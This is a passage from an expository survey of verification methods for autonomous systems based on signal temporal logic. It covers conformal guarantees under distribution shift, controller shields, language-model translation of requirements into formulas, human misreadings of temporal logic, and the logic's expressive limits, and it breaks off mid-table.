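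If ε is 0.05 or more, no number of calibration runs gives a finite limit for a 5% error rate. Keeping ε below 0.05 is a strict requirement because, if the scores are normally distributed, shifting their mean by an eighth of a standard deviation already gives a total variation distance of 0.05.

The first experiment added random noise to the altitude in one recorded F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The target was 80%, and ε was 0.142. The corrected method uses the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 calibration scores, and the uncorrected one uses the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached 80% only with the correction, while the indirect methods reached it even without one because their limits were loose enough to allow for the shift.

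In a second experiment, simulated drones had to avoid obstacles and reach a goal. Their reference speed was 6 during calibration and 5.9 in testing. The corrected direct method's results were again centred above the 80% target. A version for a logic that also describes communication between drones gave similar results. In a comparison of three predictors with a 70% target, the corrected direct method reached 78%, 69% and 87%. With only 100 test runs, 69% is well within chance variation of the target.

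These experiments support the mathematics more than they show that the method is ready for use. To validate the method, Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from trajectories recorded under the new conditions. An engineer who had hundreds of such trajectories could calibrate on them directly and would need no correction. Without them, the engineer would have to assume a value for ε. In the drone test, even a change of less than 2% in reference speed led to an ε of 0.172, more than three times what a 5% error rate allows.

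### Overriding a learned controller

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) puts a conformal monitor inside the control loop. A reinforcement-learning controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 and has to keep the airspeed within 5% of a target during the last 10 seconds of a one-minute flight. The simulation is simplified so that only airspeed and engine power vary.

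Their program, which they call a shield, predicts the next airspeed with a linear formula and adds an error margin from conformal prediction. By repeating the prediction, it looks six steps, or 0.6 seconds, ahead. It then chooses a throttle setting for which the worst-case robustness stays positive, or the setting with the highest worst-case robustness if there is none. The comparison includes the controller alone and a simpler shield that only limits how fast the throttle can change. Each number is the count of successful flights out of 20:

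| Conditions | Formula | Controller alone | Rate-limiting shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Within 5% for 10 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild disturbance | Within 4% for 8 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate disturbance | Within 3% for 6 s | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong disturbance | Within 2% for 5 s | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The strong disturbance combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed. Under this disturbance, the conformal shield clearly did better than the controller alone. Its lead over the simpler shield is less certain, because a difference at least as large as 19 against 15 would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The conformal shield also slowed the aircraft's response. After a change of target speed under nominal conditions, the airspeed settled in 6.3 seconds with the shield and 2.3 seconds with the controller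 alone.

Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, but their experiment doesn't support that. They calibrated the margin on flights without the shield and under nominal conditions, then used it with the shield and under disturbances, so neither the controller nor the environment matched the calibration data. The margin also has a 30% error rate for a single step, and over six steps those errors can add up to more than 100%. That leaves only the flight counts as evidence. By the calculation in the first table, 20 successes in 20 flights rule out only a violation rate of 14% or more, and 19 in 20 rule out only a rate of about 22% or more.

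The conformal shield uses a predictive model to search for a good throttle setting, and the rate-limiting shield does not. This search may explain the improvement, rather than the conformal margin. Separating the two effects would require a third shield with the same model and search but a margin of zero.

### Statistical reachable sets

Conformal limits on future states can also replace the enclosures of reachability analysis. They form a statistical reachable set, a tube that contains a new trajectory with a chosen probability. Computing it requires recorded runs instead of the system's equations. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) adds a correction for changed conditions, which is practical only because its method uses data efficiently. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) makes the calculation more efficient with principal component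 analysis, which describes trajectories with fewer numbers. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this line of work alongside statistical model checking.

If every trajectory inside a 95% tube satisfies the formula, a new run satisfies it with at least 95% probability. But as with exact reachable sets, checking "eventually" on a tube can fail even when every run satisfies it. The direct method avoids this because it computes the robustness of each run separately.

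### Compared with proof

A proof covers every starting state and disturbance in its model, including combinations that occur once in a billion runs. A limit from sampled runs allows some violations, and rare ones are the hardest to rule out. Nath and colleagues found seven collisions in a million simulations of a quadcopter scenario. A tester who ran only 200 of these simulations would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing no collisions. The tester would have correctly concluded that the violation rate is below 1.5%, but a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 collisions in a million runs.

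Sampled runs can include the real camera, weather and other drivers, whereas a proof needs a model of them or an assumed limit on their behavior. Such limits often come from samples, as in Lin and colleagues' proof for the taxiing aircraft. How often the real camera errors stay within those limits has to be estimated statistically, and the estimate is reliable only if the test images resemble the ones the aircraft will encounter. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) explicitly combines proof with statistical methods, using conformal limits that depend on the system's state. Such a combined guarantee is still probabilistic, and it holds only while the calibration data match the conditions of use.

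## Who writes the formulas, and do people understand them?

Proof, falsification and statistical testing all check a system against a formula, so their results are useful only if the formula expresses what people want. Experts can write the formula by hand, a language model can translate it from English, or an algorithm can infer it from recorded behaviour. In each case, someone has to read the formula and decide whether it is right, and experiments suggest that people do this poorly.

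### Writing a traffic rule by hand

German traffic law says that the distance to the vehicle ahead must, as a rule, be large enough to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. A first attempt in STL is

G( vehicle ahead in the same lane → d ≥ d_safe )

where d is the distance to that vehicle. The law gives no value for d_safe, so an engineer has to derive one. If the following car drives at speed v, reacts after δ seconds and brakes at a rate a, and the car ahead drives at speed w and brakes at a rate b, then

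d_safe = vδ + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the reaction time is one second, and both brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 30 m. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², it rises to 41 m. If "brakes suddenly" includes hitting an obstacle and stopping at once, it is 86 m. The legal text doesn't specify which of these distances applies.

The words "as a rule" allow exceptions but don't list them. One obvious exception is a car that cuts in closely from another lane, because the driver behind then violates the formula without having done anything wrong. An engineer might give that driver three seconds to restore the distance:

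G( vehicle ahead in the same lane → F[0,3](d ≥ d_safe) )

This is far too weak. A driver who tailgates for 2.9 seconds, drops back for a moment and closes up again satisfies it for the whole journey. A better version uses the operator O, "once", which looks into the past and is part of some versions of STL:

G( vehicle ahead in the same lane ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut-in) → d ≥ d_safe )

The distance now has to be safe at every moment unless a cut-in happened in the last three seconds. The engineer still has to define what counts as a cut-in and decide which lane a car is in while it straddles the lane marking. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalised a set of motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020).

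Gaps like these are common in written requirements. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) compares 130 STL specifications from scientific papers and industrial documents with their English versions. It classifies 46 of the English requirements as clear and 43 as indirect, meaning that an expert had to add implicit knowledge. It classifies the other 41 as ambiguous because they lacked key information.

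One of the indirect requirements is that a vehicle shall stay within its lane "if this is possible with the actuators it is equipped with". The published formula is G(τ < τ_max → vehicle inside its corridor), so an expert turned "if this is possible" into a limit on a single quantity, τ. Read literally, the formula suspends the lane requirement whenever τ reaches τ_max, even if the vehicle could have prevented that by steering earlier.

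### Training a model to translate

Jie He and colleagues built DeepSTL, which they describe as the first automatic translator from unrestricted English to STL. Few English requirements are publicly available with matching formulas, so they wrote a program that generated 120,000 random formulas and an English sentence for each. The formulas followed patterns they had found in the literature, and the sentences used a vocabulary of only 265 words. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to translate the sentences into formulas.

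On new sentences from the same program, DeepSTL scored 0.987 for formula accuracy, the share of symbols that match a reference formula. On 14 requirements from the literature, the score dropped to 0.712, although He and colleagues had chosen only clear requirements whose structure the tool supported. The tool's confidence was also a poor guide to errors. Of the three translations they print, the one with an error had the highest confidence.

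In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) train LLaMA 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters, first on pairs of English sentences and formulas and then by reinforcement learning with four rewards. The rewards measure whether the formula contains the right predicates, whether its translation back into English resembles the original sentence, whether its length is close to that of the reference formula, and how much its sequence of symbols overlaps with the reference formula's.

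They tested RESTL on data from DeepSTL's generator and on STL-DivEn, a more varied dataset that GPT-4 helped to write and people checked. Each test set contained 2,000 examples. The table gives formula accuracy:

| System | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, early 2024 version | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA 3 after the first training stage | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| KGST, an earlier system by the same group | 0.56 | 0.45 |
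| RESTL | 0.68 | 0.60 |

DeepSTL's score of 0.20 on its own kind of data is hard to reconcile with the original 0.987. Fang and colleagues trained it on 14,000 pairs instead of 97,200, and they may also have computed the measure differently. The general-purpose models in the comparison are old, so the table is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Five annotators compared formulas from different systems without knowing which system had produced each one. On STL-DivEn, they preferred RESTL's formula in 61% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-4's in 13.5%. The preferred formulas weren't necessarily correct. In a separate analysis of 100 RESTL formulas, Fang and colleagues counted 15 errors in operators and 18 in numerical values.

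### Matching symbols and matching meaning

Formula accuracy can be high for a formula with the wrong meaning. Fang and colleagues give an example in which, whenever a signal z₁ is below 0.2, another signal z₂ must remain below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later. The reference formula and the output of a fine-tuned LLaMA 3 model are:

G[10,150]((z₁ < 0.2) → G[1,3](z₂ < 0.3))

G[10,150]((z₁ < 0.2) → F[1,3](z₂ < 0.3))

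If every name, number, operator, comma and bracket counts as a symbol, 24 of the 25 symbols match, for an accuracy of 0.96. But the second formula only requires z₂ to drop below 0.3 at some moment in the window. If z₂ were the speed of a car near a crossing, the car could satisfy the formula by slowing down for an instant and then speeding up again.

The measure can also fail in the opposite direction. These two formulas have exactly the same meaning:

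G[0,5](d ≥ 2)

¬F[0,5](d < 2)

The extra symbol at the start of the second formula shifts everything after it, so no symbol matches the one in the same position and the accuracy is zero. He et al. acknowledge that their measures penalise such shifts heavily.

A program can instead compare the meanings of two formulas by searching for a trajectory that satisfies one and violates the other. This still assumes that the reference formula is right, and many English sentences have more than one correct formalisation. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step as the request, the next step, or any later step.

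### Translations judged by hand

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, judged each translation by its meaning. They gave six general-purpose language models 15 requirements from seven real software documents, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement into LTL (not STL) five times, producing 450 formulas.

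The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. GPT 5.2 got at least one of its five attempts right for 93% of the requirements. As Newcomb and Ochoa point out, the 93% figure is useful only if someone can recognise the correct attempt, which requires some knowledge of temporal logic.

How hard a requirement looked was a poor guide to how often the models failed. All 30 translations of one requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard were correct, because its wording mapped directly onto "if" and "until". A medium one had a success rate of only 17%. It said that a manual override is allowed except under two special conditions, e and h. A typical answer was

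G( (a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p )

where a means that automatic mode is active, p that the override is permitted, and X means "in the next step". If condition e holds, the left side of the arrow is false, and an implication with a false left side is always true. The formula therefore allows the override in exactly the cases where the requirement forbids it. Something like G((e ∨ h) → ¬p) would rule those cases out. The faulty formula looks plausible because it contains all the right conditions.

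Fifteen requirements are too few to rank the models reliably. Translating into STL would add further chances for error, because the translator also has to get every threshold and time window right. Fang and colleagues found that RESTL's most common errors were in numerical values.

### Checks on the translator

LTLGuard helps smaller language models translate written requirements into LTL. A company can run these models on its own computers, for example to keep its requirements confidential. For each requirement, LTLGuard looks up similar sentences with known formulas and adds them to the prompt. A grammar restricts the model's output to well-formed LTL. A solver then checks whether all the formulas can be true together and, if they can't, reports which ones conflict.

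Andresel and colleagues tested the components on 70 requirements. With a simple prompt and none of the tools, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote 95.7% of the formulas in valid syntax but gave only 68.5% the right meaning. Adding the grammar rules to the prompt, without enforcing them, reduced these rates to 57.1% and 34.2%.

The solver finds only some kinds of error. It can detect that one formula requires a door to stay open while another requires it to be shut, but the override formula would pass the check because it contradicts nothing.

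*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) lets the user choose how often the translation should be correct. It builds a formula piece by piece by querying a language model, and uses conformal prediction to determine which answers are plausible at each step. If several are, it queries a second model and, if necessary, the user. The correctness guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble those used for calibration and that users answer correctly.

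### Inferring formulas from recorded behaviour

An algorithm can also learn a formula from examples. In the most common version, someone labels recorded trajectories as good or bad, and the algorithm looks for a formula that the good ones satisfy and the bad ones violate. It starts from templates with open parameters, such as G[a,b](x ≥ c), and adjusts the times and thresholds until the formula separates the two groups as well as possible. Some algorithms combine several such conditions into a decision tree. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, quote a formula of this type from the literature:

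(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)

φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69)

φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)

φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

The tree first checks φ₁. If φ₁ holds, the trajectory must also satisfy φ₂; otherwise, it must satisfy φ₃. Siu and colleagues present this as a simple case.

Usually many formulas fit the same data. Suppose the recordings contain five parking manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Closest distance to the obstacle (m) | Top speed (m/s) | Label |
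|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | Good |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | Good |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | Good |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4.1 | Bad |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.5 | Bad |

G(d ≥ 1.7), G(d ≥ 2.4) and G(v ≤ 3.5) all separate the groups perfectly, although the third doesn't mention distance. A car that passes at 2 m satisfies the first formula but violates the second. More recordings would narrow the range of possible thresholds, but they wouldn't show whether distance or speed matters as long as the drivers who come close are also the ones who drive fast. The algorithm has to choose by some other rule, such as preferring the shortest formula or the one with the widest margin, and neither rule ensures that it picks the formula people had in mind.

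Learning a formula is harder without bad examples, because every recording satisfies the formula "true". The algorithm has to look for a formula that the data only just satisfy. Meng and Fan fitted the template for their driving system this way. The fitted formula describes what the drivers did, including any bad habits.

Recent versions add conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) uses it both during and after training, and Wang, Li and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 to data collected under changed conditions. For each new trajectory, these methods return a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In the parking example, a car that passes at 2 m might get both labels, meaning that the formula can't decide this case reliably. The guarantee covers only the labels, so if speed and distance always go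 together, the distance formula and the speed formula can both have a valid 95% guarantee.

### Can readers tell whether a formula is right?

Researchers often justify temporal logic by saying that people can understand it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors. Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to test it.

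Their 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that studies mathematical specification and proof. Thirteen rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. After an introduction and practice questions, each person saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid the red team, reach a flag and bring it home. Alongside each situation, the participant saw an STL specification for blue's movements and chose one of three answers:

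- every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game
- no plan can satisfy the specification
- some plan satisfies the specification but loses

Understanding a formula is harder than checking a single trajectory, because the reader has to consider all the trajectories the formula allows. If blue starts at home, it can satisfy F[0,10](at the flag) ∧ F[0,20](at home) by walking to the flag and staying there, even though the formula seems to call for a return trip. The second part is already true at the start. The formula F[0,10](at the flag ∧ F[0,10](at home)) requires blue to be at home after reaching the flag.

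Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Random guessing would score 33% on average, and always answering "every plan wins" would score 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

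Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right, averaging only 0.09 standard deviations higher for correct answers. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident in both their right and wrong answers.

The experiment also tested whether the notation was the obstacle by presenting some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, although all the formulas were fairly short.

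### Does practice with examples help?

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested a teaching method on 55 people. In their game, a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red agent. One group judged the specifications as before. Two other groups had to support each answer by drawing either three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won the game, or one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, a monitor rejected drawings that violated the specification.

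Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing and 67% with drawing and feedback. These differences are not statistically significant, although the groups that drew spent about twice as long on the task. The groups were small, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of drawing with feedback, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −6 to 16 points.

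The drawings help explain why the method didn't have a larger effect. In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories violated the specification they were meant to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to draw winning trajectories but missed the losing ones.

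The rise from 45% to 65% looks like progress, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| Presentation | Formula, text or decision tree | Formula with operators as words |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
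| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

In the first study, people who recognised that a specification was invalid but gave the wrong reason got no credit, so 45% understates how well they told valid specifications from invalid ones. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight participants who had given up, which probably raised their average. Their control group received no help from drawing and still scored 62%, so most of the 20-point difference must come from the task or the participants, not from the teaching method.

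### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which mistakes people make with LTL, whose operators STL shares. Their interest began at a research talk on robot planning, where the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They gave written surveys to students on a logic course and to 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and later asked 11 more students to think aloud. People made more errors when writing formulas than when reading them. In the written surveys, 47% of the students' translations from English into LTL were wrong, compared with 28% of the researchers'. In the other direction, the rates were 23% and 15%. The table transfers four typical mistakes to the parking example:

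| Formula | What people assume | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| (d ≥ 2) U (g ≤ 1) | The car may never reach the goal, as long as it keeps its distance | The car must reach the goal |
| (d ≥ 2) U (g ≤ 1) | The car must come closer than 2 m to the obstacle on arrival | The car may keep its distance after arrival too |
| (d < 3) → (v ≤ 1) | The car must be slow whenever it is near the obstacle | The rule applies only at the first moment, because G is missing |
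| F( stopped ∧ X G ¬stopped ) | The car stops exactly once | The car may stop many times before its last stop |

The mistake in the first row was the most common one when people checked formulas against given sequences, and half of the students in the first of these surveys made it when translating formulas into English. When people wrote formulas, the most common mistake was leaving out "always". Researchers also made the mistake in the last row, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A reviewer who shares that assumption would approve the formula.

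### Checking translated and inferred formulas

These results matter for automatic translation and inference because both leave the final judgement to a person. Suppose a language model gets 80 of 100 formulas right, and a reviewer accepts 70% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 56 right formulas and 12 wrong ones, so about 18% of the accepted formulas are wrong, compared with 20% before the review. The reviewer also rejects 24 right formulas. The acceptance rates are invented, but a bias towards answering "valid" would have this effect.

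The experiments don't measure how well engineers review formulas at work. Participants had a single session with an unfamiliar game, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their numbers to real robots. An engineer who has worked on the same vehicle for years may notice a missing condition immediately. Greenman and colleagues didn't give their participants a solver for testing formulas. But a solver doesn't catch every misreading. If the system and the formula contain the same mistake, the check finds no counterexample.

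Better displays may help. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend ltl2timeline, a program that draws an LTL formula as a timeline, together with a short explanation from the language model. Such explanations call for caution, because people in Siu and colleagues' study preferred English text but were no more accurate with it. An explanation from the model that wrote the formula may also describe what the original requirement meant instead of what the formula means.

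Example trajectories may be more promising because judging one path is easier than judging all the paths a formula allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to find a varied set of trajectories that only just satisfy the formula, because unwanted behaviour is likely to appear among them. Having a program pick the examples would also avoid people's tendency to look only for winning ones.

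Examples can also help a user choose between formulas. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, a tool from 2025 that generates several interpretations of a requirement and shows the user traces that distinguish them. For "every request is followed by a grant", it could show a trace with a request in step 1 and a grant in step 2. If the user rejects the trace, that rules out both the next-step and the later-step readings. This works only if the tool has generated the right interpretation. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, one requirement said that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many translations covered only one of these groups. If every candidate leaves out the listeners, the traces that distinguish them will not reveal the omission.

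The remaining option is to leave the checking to trained specialists. In Greenman and colleagues' study, the researchers who took part made fewer errors than the students. Siu and colleagues cite older experiments with the specification language Z in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. Both capture-the-flag studies suggest that the useful skill may be finding cases that obey the rules but defeat their purpose, a skill that auditors and lawyers practise more than logicians do. Neither study tested such professionals, and only 13 participants in one and 7 in the other rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

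## Which requirements can signal temporal logic not express?

A monitor evaluates an STL formula on one trajectory at a time, using only the recorded values. The temporal operators can only require a condition to hold at all times in a window or at some time in it. STL therefore cannot describe a set of trajectories as a whole, compare two trajectories, add up how long a condition holds, or refer to anything that was not recorded. Extensions of STL cover several of these cases, but most require more computation to check.

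### Shares and probabilities

Signal temporal logic (STL) cannot express the requirement that a path generator for a crossroad turn left in at least a third of its paths, because no single path can satisfy or violate it. Suppose two generators can produce exactly the same paths, but one turns left half the time and the other a tenth of the time. Any STL formula that holds for every path of the first also holds for every path of the second, so no formula can accept the first generator and reject the second.

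The simplest remedy is to write an ordinary formula φ for a left turn and require P(φ) ≥ 1/3, where P(φ) is the probability that φ is satisfied. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) builds probabilities into the language with a logic called HyperPSTL, in which a formula can compare two probabilities or nest one inside another.

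One path is no longer enough to decide whether the requirement is met. Out of 100 independent paths, at least 42 have to turn left before a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the true share is above a third. If the true share is 35%, the tester needs about 5,000 paths for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion. Wang and colleagues keep drawing samples until they can decide from a confidence bound, so they don't have to guess the number of samples in advance. However, recomputing an ordinary bound after every batch and stopping at the first clear result can raise the error rate above its stated level.

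### Comparing two trajectories

"A small change in the starting position changes the path only a little" is a hyperproperty, a requirement that relates several trajectories. HyperSTL can express it. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) uses this logic for robots. It puts "for all trajectories" (∀) or "for some trajectory" (∃) in front of an STL formula whose predicates may refer to more than one trajectory. For the parking car, with starting positions s₁ and s₂ and later positions p₁ and p₂, the requirement could be

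∀π₁ ∀π₂: |s₁ − s₂| ≤ 0.1 → G[0,5](|p₁ − p₂| ≤ 0.5)

A program can check a requirement that compares two runs by treating two copies of the system as one system with twice as many variables. For a drone with 12 variables, a grid of 10²⁴ points would grow to 10⁴⁸. Checking recorded runs takes much less computation, but 1,000 runs provide only 500 independent pairs.

Requirements that combine "some" with "all" are harder still. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a grid cell in the fewest possible steps. One trajectory shows whether the robot arrived, but not whether a shorter route exists. A sample of trajectories can't rule out a shorter route either, because the sample may not include it.

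A designer who has a fixed reference path r can avoid the comparison, because "stay within half a metre of r" is ordinary STL. Wang and colleagues point out that such a reference is usually unavailable for complex systems. They measured how sensitive a Toyota engine model is to errors in its parameters and how fairly work is shared in large queueing networks. A few hundred samples gave limits that cover 95% of cases for the engine and 99% for the networks, with 99% confidence.

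### Totals, counts and networks

An electrical standard allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total during any minute. STL can forbid such voltages or limit the length of each episode, but with only a limit on each episode, many short ones can still exceed the permitted total. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator C that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window. With C, the standard can be written as a requirement that the voltage stay at or below that level for at least 59,998.4 of every 60,000 milliseconds.

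Chen and colleagues state that STL can't express requirements of this kind. For sampled signals, this claim is slightly too strong, because a formula can list every permitted combination of samples. "At least three of these five samples" takes ten combinations joined by "or". At ten samples per millisecond, the voltage rule would take more than 10⁷⁹ combinations, so in practice the rule needs the new operator. Checking one trajectory still takes little computation, because the monitor only has to keep a count. Robustness can also still be defined. For "at least three of five", it is the third-largest margin, which is positive exactly when at least three margins are.

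Another solution is to record the total as an additional signal. If c is the number of milliseconds spent above the limit during the past minute, G(c ≤ 1.6) is an ordinary STL formula. Adding memory to the state in reinforcement learning works the same way. An extra signal can also hold a count. Sogokon and colleagues cite a rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of its doors there. The LTL formula for this rule is unwieldy, but a counter reduces it to one predicate. The program that computes the counter then becomes part of the specification and must also be checked.

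Groups of robots raise a similar problem. Suppose each of 20 drones must be able to contact a base station through at most three radio links. Each drone has 362 possible routes, so an STL formula would have to list 7,240 routes. Zhao and colleagues use spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which treats the drones as a network that changes as they move. Each link has a weight, such as a distance or a transmission time, and operators describe what a drone can reach through the network. The monitor has to update the network at every time step, which involves 190 pairs of drones in a group of 20 and 4,950 in a group of 100.

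### Beliefs and intentions

Sogokon and colleagues note that if people hold an autonomous system to the standards of a human operator, they may need to reason about its beliefs to decide whether an action was justified. Suppose a car brakes hard with a clear road ahead because its detector mistook a plastic bag for a child. A human driver might brake in the same way to intimidate the driver behind. The recorded positions and speeds would be identical, so no STL formula over them could distinguish the two drives.

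Recording the car's internal estimates helps to some extent. If q is the detector's estimated probability that a person is ahead and a is the acceleration in m/s², then

G( q ≥ 0.5 → F[0,1](a ≤ −3) )

requires the car to brake within a second of detecting someone. A satisfied formula doesn't show that the estimate was right or that it caused the braking. Intentions are harder, because there is usually no recorded number that represents them.

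### When a learned model supplies the predicates

A predicate can use a distance sensor's reading directly, but a predicate about a video, such as "the cyclist is visible", needs a learned detector to interpret the pixels. The detector's errors then carry over into the result of checking the formula.

Suppose a detector is right in 95% of frames and its errors are independent. It is right on all 20 frames of a short video with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. How this affects the verdict depends on the formula and the video:

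| Formula | What the video shows | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| G(visible) | Cyclist visible in all 20 frames | 64% |
| G(visible) | Cyclist missing from one frame | 2% |
| F(visible) | Cyclist never visible | 64% |
| F(visible) | Cyclist visible in one frame | 2% |

Detector errors make "always" reject some good videos and "eventually" accept some bad ones. If errors were independent across frames, the detector would need 99.7% accuracy per frame to be right on all 20 frames in 95% of videos. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, as with the taxiing aircraft's camera. If the detector is either right or wrong for a whole video, 95% accuracy per frame is enough.

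### Scoring generated videos

NeuS-V, a method from Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, scores how well a generated video follows its text prompt. Its temporal logic has no numerical predicates or time windows, so it isn't STL, but it depends on a learned detector in the same way:

1. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, turn the prompt into simple statements, such as "the cyclist turns", and a formula that connects them. There are four formulas, for objects, positions, actions and the prompt as a whole.
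2. InternVL2-8B, a model that processes images and text, receives three frames at a time and answers "yes" or "no" for each statement. The probability of its answer, after calibration, serves as a confidence score.
3. A program builds a Markov chain from these scores. Each state is a combination of true and false statements, and each transition has a probability.
4. The model checker Storm computes the probability that the chain satisfies each formula.
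5. The method ranks each probability against those of many sample videos and averages the four results.

In one example, the confidence is 0.8 for "cyclist turns" and 0.9 for "cyclist avoids obstacle", so the state in which both are true gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This treats the statements as independent, although the cyclist turned to avoid the obstacle. The chain also treats successive groups of frames as independent, so a statement with a confidence of 0.95 in each of 20 groups gets a probability of only 0.36 for "always", even if it is true throughout. The ranking in the last step can compensate for this if other videos get similarly low values.

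Twenty people rated videos that four generators had made from 160 prompts. The correlation between their ratings and NeuS-V's scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sharan and colleagues report that this is more than five times the correlation of existing measures, which implies values of only about 0.1 for those. They also changed the vision model and the number of frames it receives:

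| Vision model | Gen-3 | Pika | T2V-Turbo-v2 | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, one frame | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| InternVL2-8B, one frame | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| InternVL2-8B, three frames | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

With the Llama model, which tends to be overconfident, almost no agreement with people remains, although the method of checking is the same.

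It is less clear how much the logic itself contributes. A version without it, in which a vision model answered questions about the prompt, agreed less well with people. But that version used different vision models, including the Llama model from the table, so the difference may come from the detector. Prompts with three temporal or logical operators should benefit most from the logic, but there were only 20 of them. Their correlations range from −0.01 for Gen-3 to 0.78 for CogVideoX-5B, and with so few prompts the true correlation for Gen-3 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.43.

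NeuS-V also doesn't penalise unrequested content, because its formulas mention only what is in the prompt. The formulas have no time windows, so NeuS-V can't check a deadline such as "within 2 seconds", which appears in the paper's opening example.

### Confidence along a chain of reasoning

Text has one quantity that needs no detector, the probability that a language model assigned to each word it wrote. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, apply STL to a model's confidence as it solves a mathematics problem step by step. The signal c has one value per step, taken from word probabilities, from the model's assessment of itself or from an internal measure. They use three formulas, where Δc is the change from the previous step:

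- F(c > τ): confidence eventually exceeds a threshold
- G(Δc ≥ −ε): confidence never drops sharply
- G(|Δc| ≤ δ): confidence never changes sharply

The robustness, with negative values set to zero, becomes the confidence in the final answer. These formulas constrain the model's confidence, not the truth of its reasoning, so a wrong solution with a steady confidence of 0.95 satisfies all three if τ is 0.8. A solution can violate the second and third if the model's confidence drops when it detects a mistake, even if it then corrects the mistake.

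The test used Qwen-7B, an open language model, on 432 multiple-choice questions from China's university entrance examination and two rewritten versions of each. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after sorting answers into groups by confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both:

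| Source of confidence | Calibration error, best without STL | Calibration error, best with STL | Brier score, best without STL | Brier score, best with STL |
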